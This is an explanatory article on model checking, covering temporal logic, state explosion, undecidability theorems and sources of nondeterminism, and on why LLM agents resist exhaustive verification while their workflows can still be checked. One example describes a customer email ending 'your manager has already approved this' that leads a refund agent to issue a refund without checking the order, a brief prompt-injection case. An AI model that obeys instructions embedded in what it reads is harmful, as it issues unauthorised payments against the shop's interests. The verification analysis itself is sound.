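# Model Checking and LLM Agents: What Cannot Be Verified Directly, and What Can Be Verified About Their Workflows

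## What model checking does, and what an LLM agent consists of

Model checking is an automatic method for deciding whether every execution of a formally described system satisfies a stated property. Engineers use it on circuits, communication protocols, device drivers and embedded controllers. An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained to continue text, repeatedly chooses the next action and receives the result. The action is usually a tool call, such as a database query, a file edit or a payment. An agent's plan can have irreversible effects, including unauthorised transactions and wrong medication recommendations, according to *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies.

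Model checking gives a kind of assurance about protocols that would also be useful for agents. But it needs a complete description of the states a system can be in and the steps between them. A programmer can write such a description for the part of an agent that is ordinary code, but not for the neural network, so the two must be treated separately when asking what can be verified.

### Origins and tools

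From the 1960s on, verifying a program meant writing a proof that it was correct. *Model Checking*, the 2007 Turing Award lecture by Emerson, Clarke and Sifakis, recalls that this worked for small programs, but that proofs for large ones were too hard to construct. In 1977 Amir Pnueli proposed using temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order in time, to reason about programs that run without end, such as operating systems. In 1981 Clarke and Emerson in the United States and Queille and Sifakis in France independently found that if a system is finite, a computer can check by search whether it is correct. Clarke's *The Birth of Model Checking* quotes the claim from his paper with Emerson that proof construction is "unnecessary in the case of finite state concurrent systems".

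They were confident because, as Clarke told Communications of the ACM, many concurrent programs of the time had what he and Emerson called finite state synchronization skeletons. For instance, the part of a program that stops two processes from using a printer at once works the same way whatever they are printing, so one can leave out the data and check just the skeleton.

Model checkers now in use include SPIN, which came out of Bell Labs and checks models of concurrent software; NuSMV, which represents large sets of states symbolically; and TLC, which checks specifications written in TLA+. PRISM and Storm check systems whose steps have probabilities.

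### A door lock, checked by hand

A model checker takes a transition system as its input. As Merz (2008), in *An introduction to model checking*, defines it, this consists of a set of states, a subset of initial states, a set of action names, and a relation that lists the permitted steps, each as a triple of state, action and next state. A labelling then assigns to every state the basic facts that hold there. With labels the structure also goes by the name of Kripke structure. A run is an endless sequence of steps from an initial state, and a state is reachable if some run passes through it. (For a system that halts, one adds a dummy step that repeats the last state forever.)

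An office door with a card reader can serve as an example. A valid card draws the bolt back, and a timer pushes it out again after ten seconds. The model tracks whether the door is open and whether the bolt is out, and the label "locked" means that the bolt is out.

| State | Facts that hold | Permitted steps |
|---|---|---|
| A (initial) | locked | card, to B |
| B | neither | pull, to C; timer, to A |
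| C | open | push, to B; timer, to D |
| D | open, locked | card, to C |

B has two outgoing steps with no probabilities attached. The choice between them is non-deterministic, so a checker follows both.

Suppose the property is that the bolt is never out while the door is open, because closing the door would then slam the bolt into the frame. The search begins at A, where the door is locked and shut, which satisfies the property. The only step from A is the card, which leads to B, where the door is unlocked and shut. From B, the timer leads back to A, which the search has already visited, and a pull leads to C, where the door is unlocked and open. From C, a push leads back to B, and the timer leads to D, where the door is locked and open. This violates the property, so the search stops and returns the path to D (card, pull, timer) as the counterexample.

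A designer can see from that sequence that the fault is a timer that keeps running while the door is open. If the designer deletes the step from C to D and runs the search again, it visits A, B and C, finds no other states, and returns "yes". D is still in the table, but no run reaches it.

The procedure terminates because there are finitely many states to visit. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) therefore restricts model checking to finite-state systems. Clarke's *Model Checking*, the abstract of a talk on the method's history, also includes systems that have finite-state abstractions, which matters a good deal for LLM agents.

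### Safety, liveness and temporal logic

The property of the bolt is an invariant, which means one can check it by looking at each reachable state on its own. Many requirements are about the order of events, and one cannot check these from a single state. *Safety and Liveness Properties* (Katoen, 2019) gives the example of a cash machine that must not dispense money before the user enters a correct PIN. Whether a state in which the machine dispenses money violates this requirement depends on what happened before it.

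The cash-machine rule is still a safety property, a statement that something bad never happens, because every violation shows up after finitely many steps. Katoen calls the part of a run that contains the violation a bad prefix, and no continuation can repair it. A liveness property states that something good eventually happens. No finite part of a run can show that it has been violated, since the good thing might still happen at the next step. Both kinds are needed, because a machine that never does anything satisfies every safety property about withdrawals. As Leslie Lamport remarked in a passage that Katoen quotes, real systems do not run forever, so "eventually" is a convenient stand-in for what people want, an answer within some reasonable time.

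Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a compact notation for such properties. It adds a few operators to ordinary logic: X for "in the next state", F for "eventually", G for "always", U for "until" and W for "unless". An LTL formula holds for a system if it holds on every run. Three short ones:

- G(¬auth ⇒ ¬access), an example from Dantas and colleagues, means that in every state where the agent has not authenticated itself, it is not accessing data. This is an invariant.
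- G(req ⇒ F own), from Merz, means that whenever a process requests a resource, it later obtains it. This is liveness.
- ¬pay W approve, the same shape as a formula in Merz for "no grant before a request", means that no payment happens unless an approval has come first. This is safety, of the cash-machine kind.

The last property is weaker than it sounds, because it constrains only what happens up to the first approval. A system that makes a hundred payments after a single approval still satisfies it, and a checker would correctly report that the property holds.

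### How a checker finds a bad run

Visiting states one by one is enough to check invariants. For other properties, a standard LTL checker looks for a run that satisfies the negation of the property. For example, suppose the repaired door must eventually lock whenever it is unlocked, written G(¬locked ⇒ F locked). The negation is that from some moment on the door is never locked again.

The checker translates this negation into a Büchi automaton, a finite machine that reads endless sequences of labels and accepts exactly those that violate the property. Two locations are enough here. In the first, the automaton can read any state. Whenever the door is unlocked, it may move to the second, where it can continue only while the door stays unlocked. It accepts a sequence if it visits the second location infinitely often.

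Next the checker combines the door and the automaton. Each combined state pairs a door state with an automaton location, and both components step together. A violating run exists if and only if some reachable cycle of pairs contains an accepting location. In this example, the card takes the door from A to B, and then somebody alternately pulls and pushes it forever, each time before the ten seconds are up. Whenever a liveness property fails, there is a counterexample of this form, with a finite path followed by a loop.

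Most people would call that run unrealistic. A fairness assumption can exclude it, for instance that a timer step which keeps becoming possible eventually happens. With this assumption, the checker returns "yes".

The procedure's running time grows in proportion to the size of the system and exponentially with the length of the formula. Formulas tend to be short, so in practice the system's size is the main problem. Merz ran SPIN on a toy model of a lift. With six floors, checking the simple assertions took 9.79 seconds and checking a liveness property took 76.64 seconds. The state count for the assertions rose from 6,151 with four floors to 194,556 with six. This growth matters much more once the system contains text.

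### What a "yes" means

The checker has now proved that the office door always locks again. But someone could wedge the real door open with a chair, and the table has no step for that. In the repaired version, the only possible step once the door is open is a push. The proof is correct and covers every execution of the description, but it applies to the building only if the description allows everything that can happen there.

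Sifakis, in his part of the lecture by Emerson and colleagues, calls this requirement faithfulness. He asks for a checkable relation between the system and its description, so that whatever one proves about the description also holds for the system. He notes that engineers can generate exact finite descriptions of hardware from the circuit design, which probably explains why model checking succeeded there first. Software is harder because somebody must first define what the programming language means. Merz warns that if limits of time and memory force engineers to check an approximate description, a positive answer no longer guarantees a correct system, and an error found may come from the approximation.

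The property can also be wrong, and a model checker will still check it rigorously. *Principles of Model Checking* (Baier and Katoen, 2008) defines correctness as relative to a specification. This is a practical concern for agents because people write the agents' rules in English and increasingly use a language model to translate them into formulas. Dantas and colleagues cite tests of one such translator in which 44.4 % of the LTL formulas had the intended meaning, rising to 86.11 % when a person helped to resolve ambiguities.

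Even so, a "yes" from a model checker establishes more than testing can. A tester runs the real program on chosen inputs, and since nobody can try all paths, Baier and Katoen conclude that testing can show the presence of errors but never their absence. Testing does have the advantage of exercising the program itself rather than a description of it. So does runtime monitoring, in which a second program follows the events of the running system and reports or stops violations. A monitor checks only the execution taking place. It can block a payment that lacks an approval without needing a list of states, but it cannot show in advance whether such a payment will be attempted, and no finite observation can show that an unbounded "eventually" property has failed.

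In theorem proving, a person constructs a proof with software that checks each inference, and the proof may cover infinitely many states. *Verification and Attack Synthesis for Network Protocols* (2025), a dissertation that uses SPIN, describes theorem proving as interactive and highly flexible, and model checking as fully automatic but confined to very small domains. Both methods require a mathematical description of the thing being verified.

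### One turn of an LLM agent

For example, an agent might handle refunds for a shop. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The agent works in turns, each with the same steps.

1. The orchestrator, which is the ordinary code around the language model, assembles a prompt. It joins the shop's instructions, a list of the available tools with the arguments they take, the customer's message, and everything that has happened so far. It then cuts this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
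2. The neural network receives the tokens and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, typically many tens of thousands of them. A standard formula turns the scores z into probabilities: token i gets exp(z_i/T) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens, where the setting T, the temperature, makes the distribution flatter or sharper.
3. A sampler, again a few lines of ordinary code, draws one token from this distribution and adds it to the text. The network then runs again on the longer text. This repeats until a stop token appears or the output reaches a length limit.
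4. The orchestrator parses the output. If it finds a well-formed tool call, say a lookup of order 4471, it goes on to the next step. If the call is malformed, it may return an error message to the network or try again. If there is no call, it usually treats the text as the final answer and ends the loop.
5. The orchestrator runs the tool. The tool is code as well, but what comes back depends on the outside world: the contents of a database, a web page, an email that a stranger wrote.
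6. The orchestrator appends the result to the history, and the next turn begins with a longer prompt.

The network takes part only in the second step, where it maps a sequence of tokens to a list of probabilities. It can affect anything else only through those probabilities. An agent issues a refund when the sampled text contains a request for one and the orchestrator calls the payment function. Code placed between the fourth and fifth steps can refuse such a request.

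That boundary is somewhat less clear in products than in theory. Some providers run tools such as web search on their own servers, so the developer cannot see part of the orchestrator. A tool can also be so general that the orchestrator's control over it means little. If a tool can run any shell command, a single permitted call may do almost anything the account's permissions allow.

Checking such a program requires expressing its loop as a transition system. Dantas and colleagues define each state as the agent's task state, memory and history of tool calls. The steps between states are actions, and the labels are facts like "authenticated" or "budget exceeded". Because an agent's plan ends, they interpret LTL over finite sequences, where "eventually" means "before the run ends" and a finished run can refute an "eventually" claim. They describe two ways to obtain the transition system. One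 builds it from a plan the agent has produced, and so covers that plan. The other fixes it in advance and includes the language model as a component with non-deterministic answers.

This is familiar work for five of the six steps, at least when the tools are simple, because a programmer can read the orchestrator's code and write down which step may follow which. The second step is harder. In the programs that Clarke and Emerson studied, the data did not affect the synchronization, so a description could omit it without losing anything. In an agent, the text determines the probabilities of the next action, and one sentence in a retrieved email can change which tool the output names. A description that omits the text can show that the agent chooses among tools at that step, but gives no information about which one it will choose.

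## Why the states of an LLM agent cannot be enumerated

The obvious repair is to put the text into the description. Each state would then record everything the network is about to read, which is enough to fix the probabilities of the next action. The trouble is that nobody can check such a description exhaustively. The argument has four premises:

1. A model checker can cover every execution only if the reachable states form a finite set that it can store, or a set that it can represent compactly.
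2. An LLM agent's next action depends on its whole context, meaning all the text that the orchestrator gives the network for that turn.
3. A state has to contain whatever determines the permitted next steps, so the context belongs to the state.
4. There are too many contexts to store, and nobody has found a compact representation that preserves what the network will do with them.

If all four hold, no model checker can both cover every execution of an LLM agent and track what makes the agent choose one action over another.

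### Counting contexts

Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the context has room for 1,000 of them, about a page and a half of English. Each position can hold any of 10^5 tokens, so there are (10^5)^1000 = 10^5000 full contexts, and shorter ones add almost nothing to the total. By comparison, Merz's lift with six floors had 194,556 states. A context of 1,000 tokens is very small for an agent, since the list of tools alone can take up that much. Many commercial models accept 200,000 tokens, which gives 10^1,000,000 contexts.

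Nearly all of these contexts are gibberish, but the sensible ones alone are too many to enumerate. If sensible text allowed just two alternatives at every tenth position, a context of 1,000 tokens would have 2^100 versions, or about 1.3 × 10^30. A machine that visited a billion of them per second would need about forty trillion years. A checker visits only reachable states, but most of the gibberish is reachable too. A customer can type anything, and the formula that turns scores into probabilities gives every token a probability above zero, unless rounding or a cut-off in the sampler removes the least likely ones.

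The context is also only part of the state. If an agent can write notes to a file in its third turn and read them in its fortieth, the file's contents affect what it does later, so they are part of the state too. A file of one million bytes has about 10^2,400,000 possible contents, and the number of contexts must be multiplied by this number. The same applies to each database the agent can query. Web pages are worse, because other people change them while the agent is running.

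### Why a large number is not enough

A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries about 16.6 bits, so the 10^5000 possible sequences of 1,000 tokens correspond to roughly 16,600 bits, or two kilobytes, of memory. Any program with two kilobytes of memory has about as many conceivable states, and engineers have verified programs with far more memory than that.

Model checking can work even when there are infinitely many states. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) verifies small neural controllers in simulated worlds whose states are lists of real numbers. This is possible because a few linear inequalities can describe a whole region of states at once, such as every position in which a pole leans by less than nine degrees. The first premise is therefore true only because of its second half. There are too many contexts to list one by one, so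 model checking depends on whether someone can describe large sets of them briefly without losing the information that determines the next action.

This would be easy if most of the context were irrelevant, as the printed documents were for Clarke and Emerson. But in a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, the computation at each position can draw on every earlier position. Any token can therefore make a difference, though most changes probably don't. For example, a refund request that opens with "hi" instead of "hello" will rarely lead to a different tool. The second premise is thus too strong if it means that every word matters every time, but the argument only requires that nobody can tell in advance which words can safely be left out. A programmer can see from ordinary code that a variable never enters a condition, but can't read a network's weights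 in the same way to see which words are irrelevant.

Orchestrators shorten contexts in practice by dropping old tool results or replacing a long history with a summary. This makes the state smaller, but the summary is still text, often written by a language model.

The third premise follows from the definition of a transition system, in which the permitted steps depend only on the current state. Suppose the refund agent has read an email about a broken kettle. If the email ends with "your manager has already approved this", the agent issues the refund. Without that sentence, it looks up the order first. Now suppose the description treats both situations as one state. If it permits only the lookup, it misses a real execution, and a "yes" from the checker cannot be relied on. If it permits both steps, it is safe to use but no longer records why the agent issues the refund. Permitting both makes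 it possible to verify the surrounding workflow, but it gives up on predicting the model.

### Too large, or undecidable?

Verifying LLM agents that have a fixed context window and no other memory is decidable, which means that an algorithm can give the correct answer for every such agent in finite time. There are finitely many contexts, and the network computes with numbers of limited precision, often 16 bits each. In principle, a program could run the network on every context, record which tokens can follow, and stop. People sometimes make the stronger claim that verifying LLM agents is undecidable, but for these agents the only obstacle is that there are too many contexts to check.

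External memory changes the picture if it has no upper limit. A finite controller that can write to and read from unlimited storage has the ingredients of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. If the agent can follow a table of instructions reliably, then asking whether it ever reaches a certain state is as hard as the halting problem, the question whether a given program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved undecidable in 1936. An agent with a shell tool gets there more directly. It can write a program and run it, and whether the program ever returns is the halting problem itself, with no contribution from the neural network. (Real disks are finite, so a purist could say that this too is only a matter of size.)

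The published theorems concern different systems. The result people usually have in mind is in *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2021). The agent in that paper is a feed-forward network with rectified linear units (ReLU), which replace negative numbers with zero. It has no memory, and maps the current state of its environment, a list of real numbers, to an action. The environment then updates its state by a piecewise-linear rule. The properties to be checked are written in computation tree logic (CTL), a temporal logic whose formulas quantify over the possible futures of a state, and the basic facts are linear inequalities. The paper's first theorem is that no algorithm can decide, for every such system, whether a given condition eventually comes true on all paths.

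The proof simulates a Turing machine with four numbers: the machine's internal state, the symbol under its head, and two decimal fractions for the tape to the left and right of the head. Each digit after the decimal point stands for one cell, with the nearest cell first. Suppose the left part is 0.12 and the right part is 0.21, and the machine writes a 1 and moves right. The left part becomes (1 + 0.12)/10 = 0.112. Multiplying the right part by ten gives 2.1, so the new symbol under the head is 2 and the right part becomes 0.1. A piecewise-linear rule can do all this arithmetic, so a method that could always decide whether the system reaches a given condition would also solve the halting problem.

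Two details of the proof limit what it implies for LLM agents. First, it requires numbers with unlimited precision, because the tape can grow by a digit with every step. A 16-bit floating-point number holds only about three digits. Second, the network in the construction outputs the same action whatever it observes, and the environment performs the whole computation. Akintunde and colleagues also give the reverse construction, in which the environment copies the agent's action and the network does the computing. The problem is undecidable because of the loop between the network and the environment, together with exact real arithmetic.

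Non-determinism does not cause the undecidability either. Akintunde and colleagues prove the theorem for deterministic environments, and the result for non-deterministic ones, and for CTL as a whole, follows as a corollary. *Can Formal Methods Apply to Agent Security?*, a blog post on agent orchestration, cites the undecidability of verifying neural agents as part of an objection based on non-determinism, and the title of the paper by Akintunde and colleagues could suggest the same reading.

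Hosseini and colleagues prove that verification is also undecidable for agents with memory and for LTL over linear inequalities, again with real-valued states. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) notes that if the controlled system has non-linear dynamics, as an aircraft does, safety is undecidable whether or not the controller is a neural network. In both frameworks with piecewise-linear rules, the problem becomes decidable when each formula covers only a fixed number of steps. For bounded CTL, Akintunde and colleagues show that the problem is in coNExpTime and is PSPACE-hard, so an algorithm that is fast in the worst case is unlikely.

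None of these theorems applies to a program that samples tokens from a finite vocabulary. An argument about LLM agents should therefore be based on undecidability only where the agent has unlimited storage or can run arbitrary code. Otherwise, it should be based on the size of the state space.

### Four ways to shrink a state space, and what they need

Large state counts are an old problem in model checking. The standard remedies each exploit some regularity in the system, and they have made it possible to check many systems with extremely large numbers of states.

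Symbolic representation replaces a list of states with a formula that they satisfy. The repaired office door had three reachable states, so a building with 1,000 such doors has 3^1000, or about 10^477. One formula describes all of them with 1,000 short clauses, each ruling out that a particular door is open while its bolt is out. As *Can Formal Methods Apply to Agent Security?* explains, a solver such as Z3 works on formulas from the start. TLC searches through the reachable states, whereas a user of Z3 negates the safety property and asks whether anything can satisfy the result. If nothing can, the property holds.

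The formula for the building is short because each door follows a short rule that doesn't depend on the other doors. The only known formula for "contexts after which the agent requests a refund" is the network's own arithmetic, written out in full. A model with ten billion weights performs roughly ten billion multiplications per token, and a tool call can be dozens of tokens long. Almost every weight affects every output, so the formula does not split into small parts that a solver could treat separately. Akintunde and colleagues note that even for plain ReLU networks, it is NP-complete to decide whether some input from a given set produces an output in another given set. All known methods for such problems take exponential time in the worst case.

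Partial-order reduction avoids exploring every order of independent steps. Steps are independent if they commute, meaning that doing a and then b has the same result as doing b and then a. Ten independent steps by ten processes can occur in 10! = 3,628,800 orders, but the checker can follow just one if they all lead to the same state and the property does not depend on the order. Two database lookups by the refund agent commute for the database but not for the agent, because the orchestrator appends their results to the history in order of arrival, so the network reads a different text in each case. An orchestrator can restore some independence by sorting the results of parallel calls before the network reads them, but not when the second call depends on what the first one returned.

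Bounded checking looks for violations only within the first k steps of an execution, by translating those steps into a single set of constraints for a solver. The method is popular because many bugs appear early. Hosseini and colleagues applied it to a simulated moon landing in wind, where the controller was a network with two recurrent layers of 32 units and perhaps a few thousand weights. They checked whether the craft's tilt stays within a limit at a given step. This took about 50 seconds for step 5 and, depending on the tilt limit, between 396 and 553 seconds for step 10. An older method exceeded the 10,000-second time limit at step 6.

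The number of steps is only part of the problem for an LLM agent, because limiting it does not limit how many things can happen at each step. The method of Akintunde and colleagues assumes that at most b different environment states can follow any action. For a safety property over k steps, their constraint program grows in proportion to k times b times the size of the system description. In one of their examples, an agent crosses a frozen lake, and b is 3 because the agent may move in the chosen direction or slide to either side. For the refund agent, b is the number of different emails a customer could send.

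A bounded check also does not cover what happens after step k. That requires an inductive invariant, a set of states that includes every initial state and that no step can leave. If the property holds in every state of the set, it holds forever. Hosseini and colleagues found such sets for a controller with two layers of 16 units and so proved that it keeps a pole balanced indefinitely. For an LLM agent, the context would have to stay in the set whatever the network writes and whatever the customer replies. The orchestrator can enforce some such sets, for instance "contexts without card numbers" if a filter strips card numbers from every message. Beyond what code enforces, the obvious candidate is the set of all contexts, which cannot prove the property because it includes the contexts that violate it.

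Abstraction refinement starts from a deliberately coarse description that permits more behavior than the real system does. If the checker finds no violation, the real system has none either. If it finds one, the next step is to check whether the real system can produce it. If it can't, the false alarm shows which detail was missing, and the checker runs again on a slightly finer description.

Hosseini and colleagues use a tiny network to show how a false alarm arises. The network has two inputs between 0 and 1. At each step it subtracts the first input from the second and replaces a negative result with zero. It then subtracts the sum of the two inputs, adds its own previous output, and again replaces a negative result with zero. The property to verify is that the third output is at most 2. A coarse analysis that tracks only upper and lower limits gives upper limits of 1, 2 and 3 for the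 first three outputs, so it cannot confirm the property. But the difference and the sum come from the same two inputs, and the difference can never be larger than the sum. An analysis that accounts for this shows that the output is always 0.

Here the missing detail was visible in the equations. In a conventional program, it is usually a condition in the code, such as whether a counter is above zero. With an LLM agent, both dismissing a false alarm and refining the description are difficult. To dismiss an alarm, one would have to show that no text leads the network to the suspicious sequence of actions, and trying ten thousand texts without success does not show that. Even if the alarm is false, the network contains no list of named conditions from which to pick the distinction that the next description should add, so the coarse first description remains, with no systematic way to refine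 it.

### Plans of 5 to 30 actions

The verified systems that Dantas and colleagues reviewed handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, where an action is a tool call, a subtask handed to another agent, or a physical movement. But they write that plans for SWE-bench, a benchmark in which an agent fixes real bugs in software projects, may involve hundreds of actions. None of the 38 studies they reviewed demonstrated model checking at that length.

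The states of an LLM agent cannot be enumerated because their number grows exponentially with the length of the plan. If an agent chooses among ten tools at every step, there are 10^5 possible sequences of five calls, 10^30 of thirty and 10^300 of three hundred, even without counting the arguments. If several agents run side by side, their state counts multiply.

The computation needed for checking seems to depend more on how many alternatives a description allows at each step, and how much of the context it retains, than on the number of actions. A finished plan of 300 actions is a single path with 301 states, which a computer can check almost instantly. Different sequences also lead to the same state if the description records only a few facts, such as whether an approval has been given. Dantas and colleagues mention a checker that handles workflow graphs of up to 5,000 nodes in under a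 second, and such graphs leave out the text.

The evidence for the range of 5 to 30 is also thin. In their table of verification costs, Dantas and colleagues attribute it to a single study, in which a language model translated plans into transition systems and nobody verified that the translations kept the plans' meaning. The range is not among the nine principal claims whose certainty they grade. When they later repeated their search, they found ten eligible studies that the review had missed. The range is therefore best read as a record of what researchers had tried by May 2026 rather than a measured upper limit, although nothing in the review suggests that anyone has come close to hundreds of actions with the alternatives left open.

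Two of the proposed directions would avoid verifying the long plan as a whole. One is to verify only the stretches where a mistake is dangerous. The other is to cut the plan into segments, each of which guarantees a condition that the next one relies on.

### Properties without labels

Even a checker with unlimited memory would need labels for the states. Labels are easy to supply when the state consists of numbers with a known meaning. For the frozen lake, Akintunde and colleagues use a nine-square grid and a list of nine numbers. The agent has reached the goal if the ninth number is above 0.9, and it has avoided the holes if the third and seventh are below 0.1. For the refund agent, the orchestrator's records show whether a payment has gone out and whether anyone approved it.

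Suppose the shop wants its agent never to deceive a customer. It can easily write this requirement as G(reply ⇒ ¬deceptive), which is a syntactically valid formula. To evaluate the formula, a checker must determine whether "deceptive" holds in each state, but there is no agreed function that takes a text and returns the answer. Until someone defines one, the formula has no truth value, and more computing power would not help.

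People can often tell whether a particular reply is deceptive, but a rule based only on the reply's text cannot capture that judgement. "Your refund will arrive on Friday" is honest if the payment went out this morning, and deceptive if the agent has just read that the payment failed. Whether a reply is harmful also depends on context. Recommending the right dose of a painkiller for an adult can be dangerous if the patient is a small child.

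The shop can replace the vague word with a label that its software can compute. For example, the software can check whether a reply promises a refund date while the payment record is marked as failed, provided that the agent has to put the date in a separate field. It can also detect a card number in a reply with a pattern match. Both labels are much narrower than deception or harm. Alternatively, the shop can train a classifier and use its output as the label. The formula then has a truth value, but it rules out only replies that the classifier flags, so a deceptive reply that the classifier misses still satisfies it.

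## Which kinds of non-determinism obstruct model checking

Model checking does not require a system that always does the same thing, so the non-determinism of language models is not by itself an argument against applying it to LLM agents. With most deployed agents, the same request can lead to different actions on different days. A checker handles such a choice by following each option, as it did with the office door's choice between a pull and the timer. Model checking has handled non-deterministic choices since 1981, because nobody can predict which process in a concurrent program will run next.

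But people also use the word for other things, and some of them do cause trouble for a checker.

| Source of variation | Example for the refund agent | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Unspecified choice | The agent may look up the order, issue a refund or ask a colleague | A list of the options |
| Random sampling | The sampler draws "escalate" although "look up" had a higher score | The probability of each option |
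| Numerical variation | At temperature zero, the same prompt gets a different reply when the server is busy | A fixed function from prompts to outputs |
| Model updates | The provider replaces the network in March | A version that stays the same |
| Adversarial input | A customer's email contains instructions for the agent | A bound on what the adversary can do |

### Choice among listed options

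A programmer can nearly always supply the list of tools, because the orchestrator already has it and can reject any call to a tool not on it. With six tools, the description needs one outgoing step for each tool, one for a final answer, and one for malformed output. The checker does not need the probability of each step.

Tool-call arguments are harder to list. If the orchestrator accepts only the customer's own orders and refunds up to the price paid, the possible calls are finite, and the description can sort the amounts into a few groups, such as "up to £50" and "above £50". The body of an email or a shell command has far too many possible values for this, so the description can record only that the agent sent some text or ran some command. How much the description can list therefore depends mostly on how narrow the tools are. Workflow verification is based on treating the whole language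 model as a free choice among such options.

### Sampling from the token distribution

Claiming that an agent usually behaves well requires probabilities. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a support agent with four possible next tokens, which stand for looking up an order, escalating the case, asking for clarification and denying the request. At temperature 1, softmax turns their scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 into probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. The probability of looking up the order rises to 0.869 at temperature 0.5 and falls to 0.453 at temperature 2.

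These four numbers hold for only one context, and a differently worded complaint produces different numbers. If they were the same every time the agent reached this step, one could use them as transition probabilities in a Markov chain and check it with PRISM or Storm. But if the chain merges all complaints into one state, that state has no single probability of escalation, only an average that depends on which customers write in.

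A real action also consists of many tokens, and different texts can lead to the same call. The probability of a refund is therefore the sum of the probabilities of all texts the orchestrator would parse as a refund, including any reasoning the model might write first. There are too many such texts to add up, so researchers estimate the probabilities by running the agent repeatedly, and some have learned Markov chains from these runs.

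When an LLM agent repeats a task, its choice of tools varies less than its text. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B, on 19 tasks, running each task ten times per model at temperature 1.0. The tools were simulated and always returned the same answer to the same call, so any difference came from the model or its server. The average similarity between runs was 0.87 for the sequence of tool names and 0.69 for the arguments, where 1 means identical. Fewer than 5% of the final replies matched word for word. When two runs diverged, they did so within the first two steps in 60% of cases.

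Yagubyan calls the variation in arguments benign because it did not predict whether a run passed the study's checks, whereas variation in the tool sequence did. Variation in a search query or the wording of a message is plausibly benign, but in the refund shop, calling the same tool with a different amount can be a serious error.

These models are fairly old, but newer ones also vary. *ChiProgramBench* (2026) tests whether agents can rebuild a circuit by experimenting with its pins, and reports two trials on each of 18 tasks. Without guidance about the circuit's function, the two scores differed by an average of 15.4 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra and 16.0 for Claude Opus 5.5. With guidance, the gaps fell to 11.0 and 7.1 points. GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max had small gaps, but only because both of their trials scored near zero, so a small gap doesn't necessarily mean that an agent performs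 well.

The randomness in sampling is optional in principle. Samplers use a pseudo-random number generator, which produces the same sequence of numbers whenever it starts from the same seed. One can also set the temperature to zero, which in practice makes the sampler always take the token with the highest score. If the seed, weights, context, decoding settings and arithmetic are all fixed, the output is always the same, but the arithmetic is difficult to fix.

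### Different outputs at temperature zero

Computers store real numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost when the computer rounds the first sum, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1. A language model adds up millions of numbers for each token, and if its top two tokens have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can swap their order.

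Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes the changing order of additions to batching. A server processes requests from several users together, and the fastest way to divide up the additions depends on how many requests there are. The reply to one user can therefore depend on how busy the server is. The usual explanation is that a graphics processor (GPU) has many cores working at once and adds their results in the order in which they finish. The paper argues that this is mostly wrong, because repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gives results that are identical to the last bit.

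To measure the effect, Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

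In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They ran 350 requests one at a time, then again on a server that batched them. The two outputs for each request usually agreed for hundreds of tokens. After the first mismatch, they had almost nothing in common, since each new token depends on those before it.

Differences between runs affect whether an agent's task succeeds. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks, using three models and two orchestrators and repeating the benchmark ten times in each configuration. At temperature zero, Qwen3-32B with one of the orchestrators solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the tasks, depending on the repetition. Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the spread between repetitions for any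 of the six pairings of model and orchestrator. Some of that spread may come from the tools, for example from timing. With the simpler orchestrator, DeepSWE-preview also solved far fewer tasks at temperature zero (20.4%) than at temperature 1.0 (31.4%).

Numerical variation is a smaller problem for a checker that works with probabilities. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that, on competition mathematics problems, the top token's probability varied between set-ups with an average standard deviation of 0.003 to 0.006 for four models using the common 16-bit format BF16. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the variation matters for probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and is negligible near 0 and 1. Giving the checker a small interval instead of a single number could allow for errors of this size. How a customer phrases a complaint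 probably changes the probabilities far more than numerical variation does.

### What deterministic inference costs, and what it leaves open

Thinking Machines also published a remedy that keeps the order of additions the same for every batch size. With this change, all 1,000 Feynman replies were identical. Two widely used open-source inference servers, vLLM and SGLang, have since added modes based on the idea.

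In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) define what such a mode should guarantee. With the model and deployment fixed, any two requests with the same prompt and initial sampler state must get scores that are identical in every bit up to the end of the shorter output. When they tested existing modes with Llama3.1-8B, three of the four set-ups passed every comparison. With Gemma3-4B, all four had mismatches in every category of test. For instance, when the server split a long prompt into pieces of different sizes, neither of vLLM's set-ups matched in any of 90 comparisons. Factors other than batch size can therefore also change the arithmetic.

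Their own server, Vosti, passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models and has a machine-checked proof. The proof covers the scheduler and the cache, which are ordinary code, and treats each numerical operation as an unknown function that always returns the same result for the same input. A second tool checks that the GPU programs have this property. The proof needed about 65,000 lines for 14,000 lines of server code, and it relies on the compiler and the GPU working as assumed. So far it covers only a single GPU and does not cover mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts.

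Estimates of the cost vary widely:

- Thinking Machines generated 1,000 short replies in 26 seconds with the default server, in 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and in 42 after improving one component.
- Gond and colleagues measured SGLang with eleven simultaneous requests. Throughput fell by 56 %, from 931 to about 415 tokens per second, even though only one request needed a deterministic answer. Their alternative generates tokens the fast way, recomputes them in a fixed order and discards any that differ.
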